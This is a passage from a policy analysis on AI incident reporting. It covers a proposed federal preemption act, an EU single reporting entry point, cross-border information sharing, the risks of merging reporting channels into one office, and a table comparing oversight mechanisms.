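Congress is considering the package that produced the FRONTIER Act, which would move frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to the office of one of the package's sponsors. Companies would have one set of rules, but if federal officials enforced them weakly, the states could no longer enforce their own. California's approach keeps the state duty as a fallback. Representative Jay Obernolte, another sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a hearing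 on the act in November and that the pieces could reach a floor vote in December.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company would file once, and the system would send the information to the right authorities. The proposal covers reports under several laws on cybersecurity, data protection and financial firms, but not reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. If it were extended to cover those, a company would not have to report the same event separately to its data protection authority and the AI Office.

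Governments can also share reports across borders. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with authorities elsewhere under a suitable confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena think this could give American officials useful warnings from the AI Office. Sharing in the other direction could be harder, because some US state laws restrict how officials share what they learn from companies' assessments of their internal models. A warning about the string could therefore stay in one state agency while the same attack spread elsewhere.

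Companies reasonably object to wider sharing because each recipient could leak their secrets. Officials could limit the first message to the affected systems, the danger and the urgent repairs, and share further details only with agencies that need them.

### The risks of a single channel

Joining channels doesn't require one organisation to hold everything. Merging them could make reports easier to find while creating four other problems.

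Sending all reports to one office creates a single point of failure, because its budget cuts and mistakes affect everyone. An office can also lose its leaders quickly. CAISSI hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press. The law a channel depends on can lapse too. In November, CNA reported that the 2015 act protecting companies that share cyber threat information was due to expire in December. A second channel with its own staff and legal basis would keep some information moving if the first failed.

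**Political control.** Officials who control the only channel could bury a report that embarrasses an ally or exaggerate one about an opponent. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone has changed a finding. Publishing reports on a fixed schedule and sending copies to congressional committees would make interference easier to notice.

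Michael's role creates a more direct conflict of interest. His department is in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic would have to report its failures to the system he is building. He has also threatened to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Such threats may persuade companies to report incidents that would come out anyway, but they give companies less reason to volunteer a near miss that nobody else knows about.

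A central database would concentrate the security risk, because a thief who broke into it could obtain details of unrepaired flaws in every major model. The central body could reduce the damage by holding only an index of reports and leaving the dangerous details with the developers that need them. A leak from one developer would then reveal flaws in only that company's models, although a flaw like the nonsense string would still work on others.

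Merging the channels could make companies less candid, since the Frontier Model Forum's concern that legal duties discourage sharing applies here too. In an invented example, companies might volunteer 60 of a year's 100 near misses to a confidential body but give only 20 to a regulator. Moving all reporting to the regulator would then lose 40 reports, even if it made the remaining 20 easier to analyse. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but the lost reports would cover the events that outsiders are least likely to discover. Compulsory reports of serious incidents and confidential reports of near misses could remain separate and still use the same definitions and flaw numbers.

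### What each mechanism could improve

The mechanisms work on different parts of the problem, so several could operate together. The table assumes that developers take part and that each mechanism has enough staff and money.

| Mechanism | Coverage | Timeliness | Comparability | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common records | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Better, if everyone applies the definitions alike | Better, if the record includes enough detail to repeat a test |
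| Public register of tests | Shows readers which results are missing | Depends on when withheld results come out | Better, because entries give the version and conditions | Makes selective disclosure easier to detect |
| Clearinghouse for flaws | Reaches every affected developer, and the public through statistics | Faster warnings after someone finds a flaw | Better, with one severity scale | Better, because outsiders reproduce the flaws |
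| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Better for whoever may read their findings | Faster if they work there continuously | Limited unless they use common standards | Better, if they choose what to examine |
| Single government intake | Better for government, and for the public only if officials publish | Faster warnings after a company notices an incident | Better, with one definition of an incident | Limited unless officials can check the reports |
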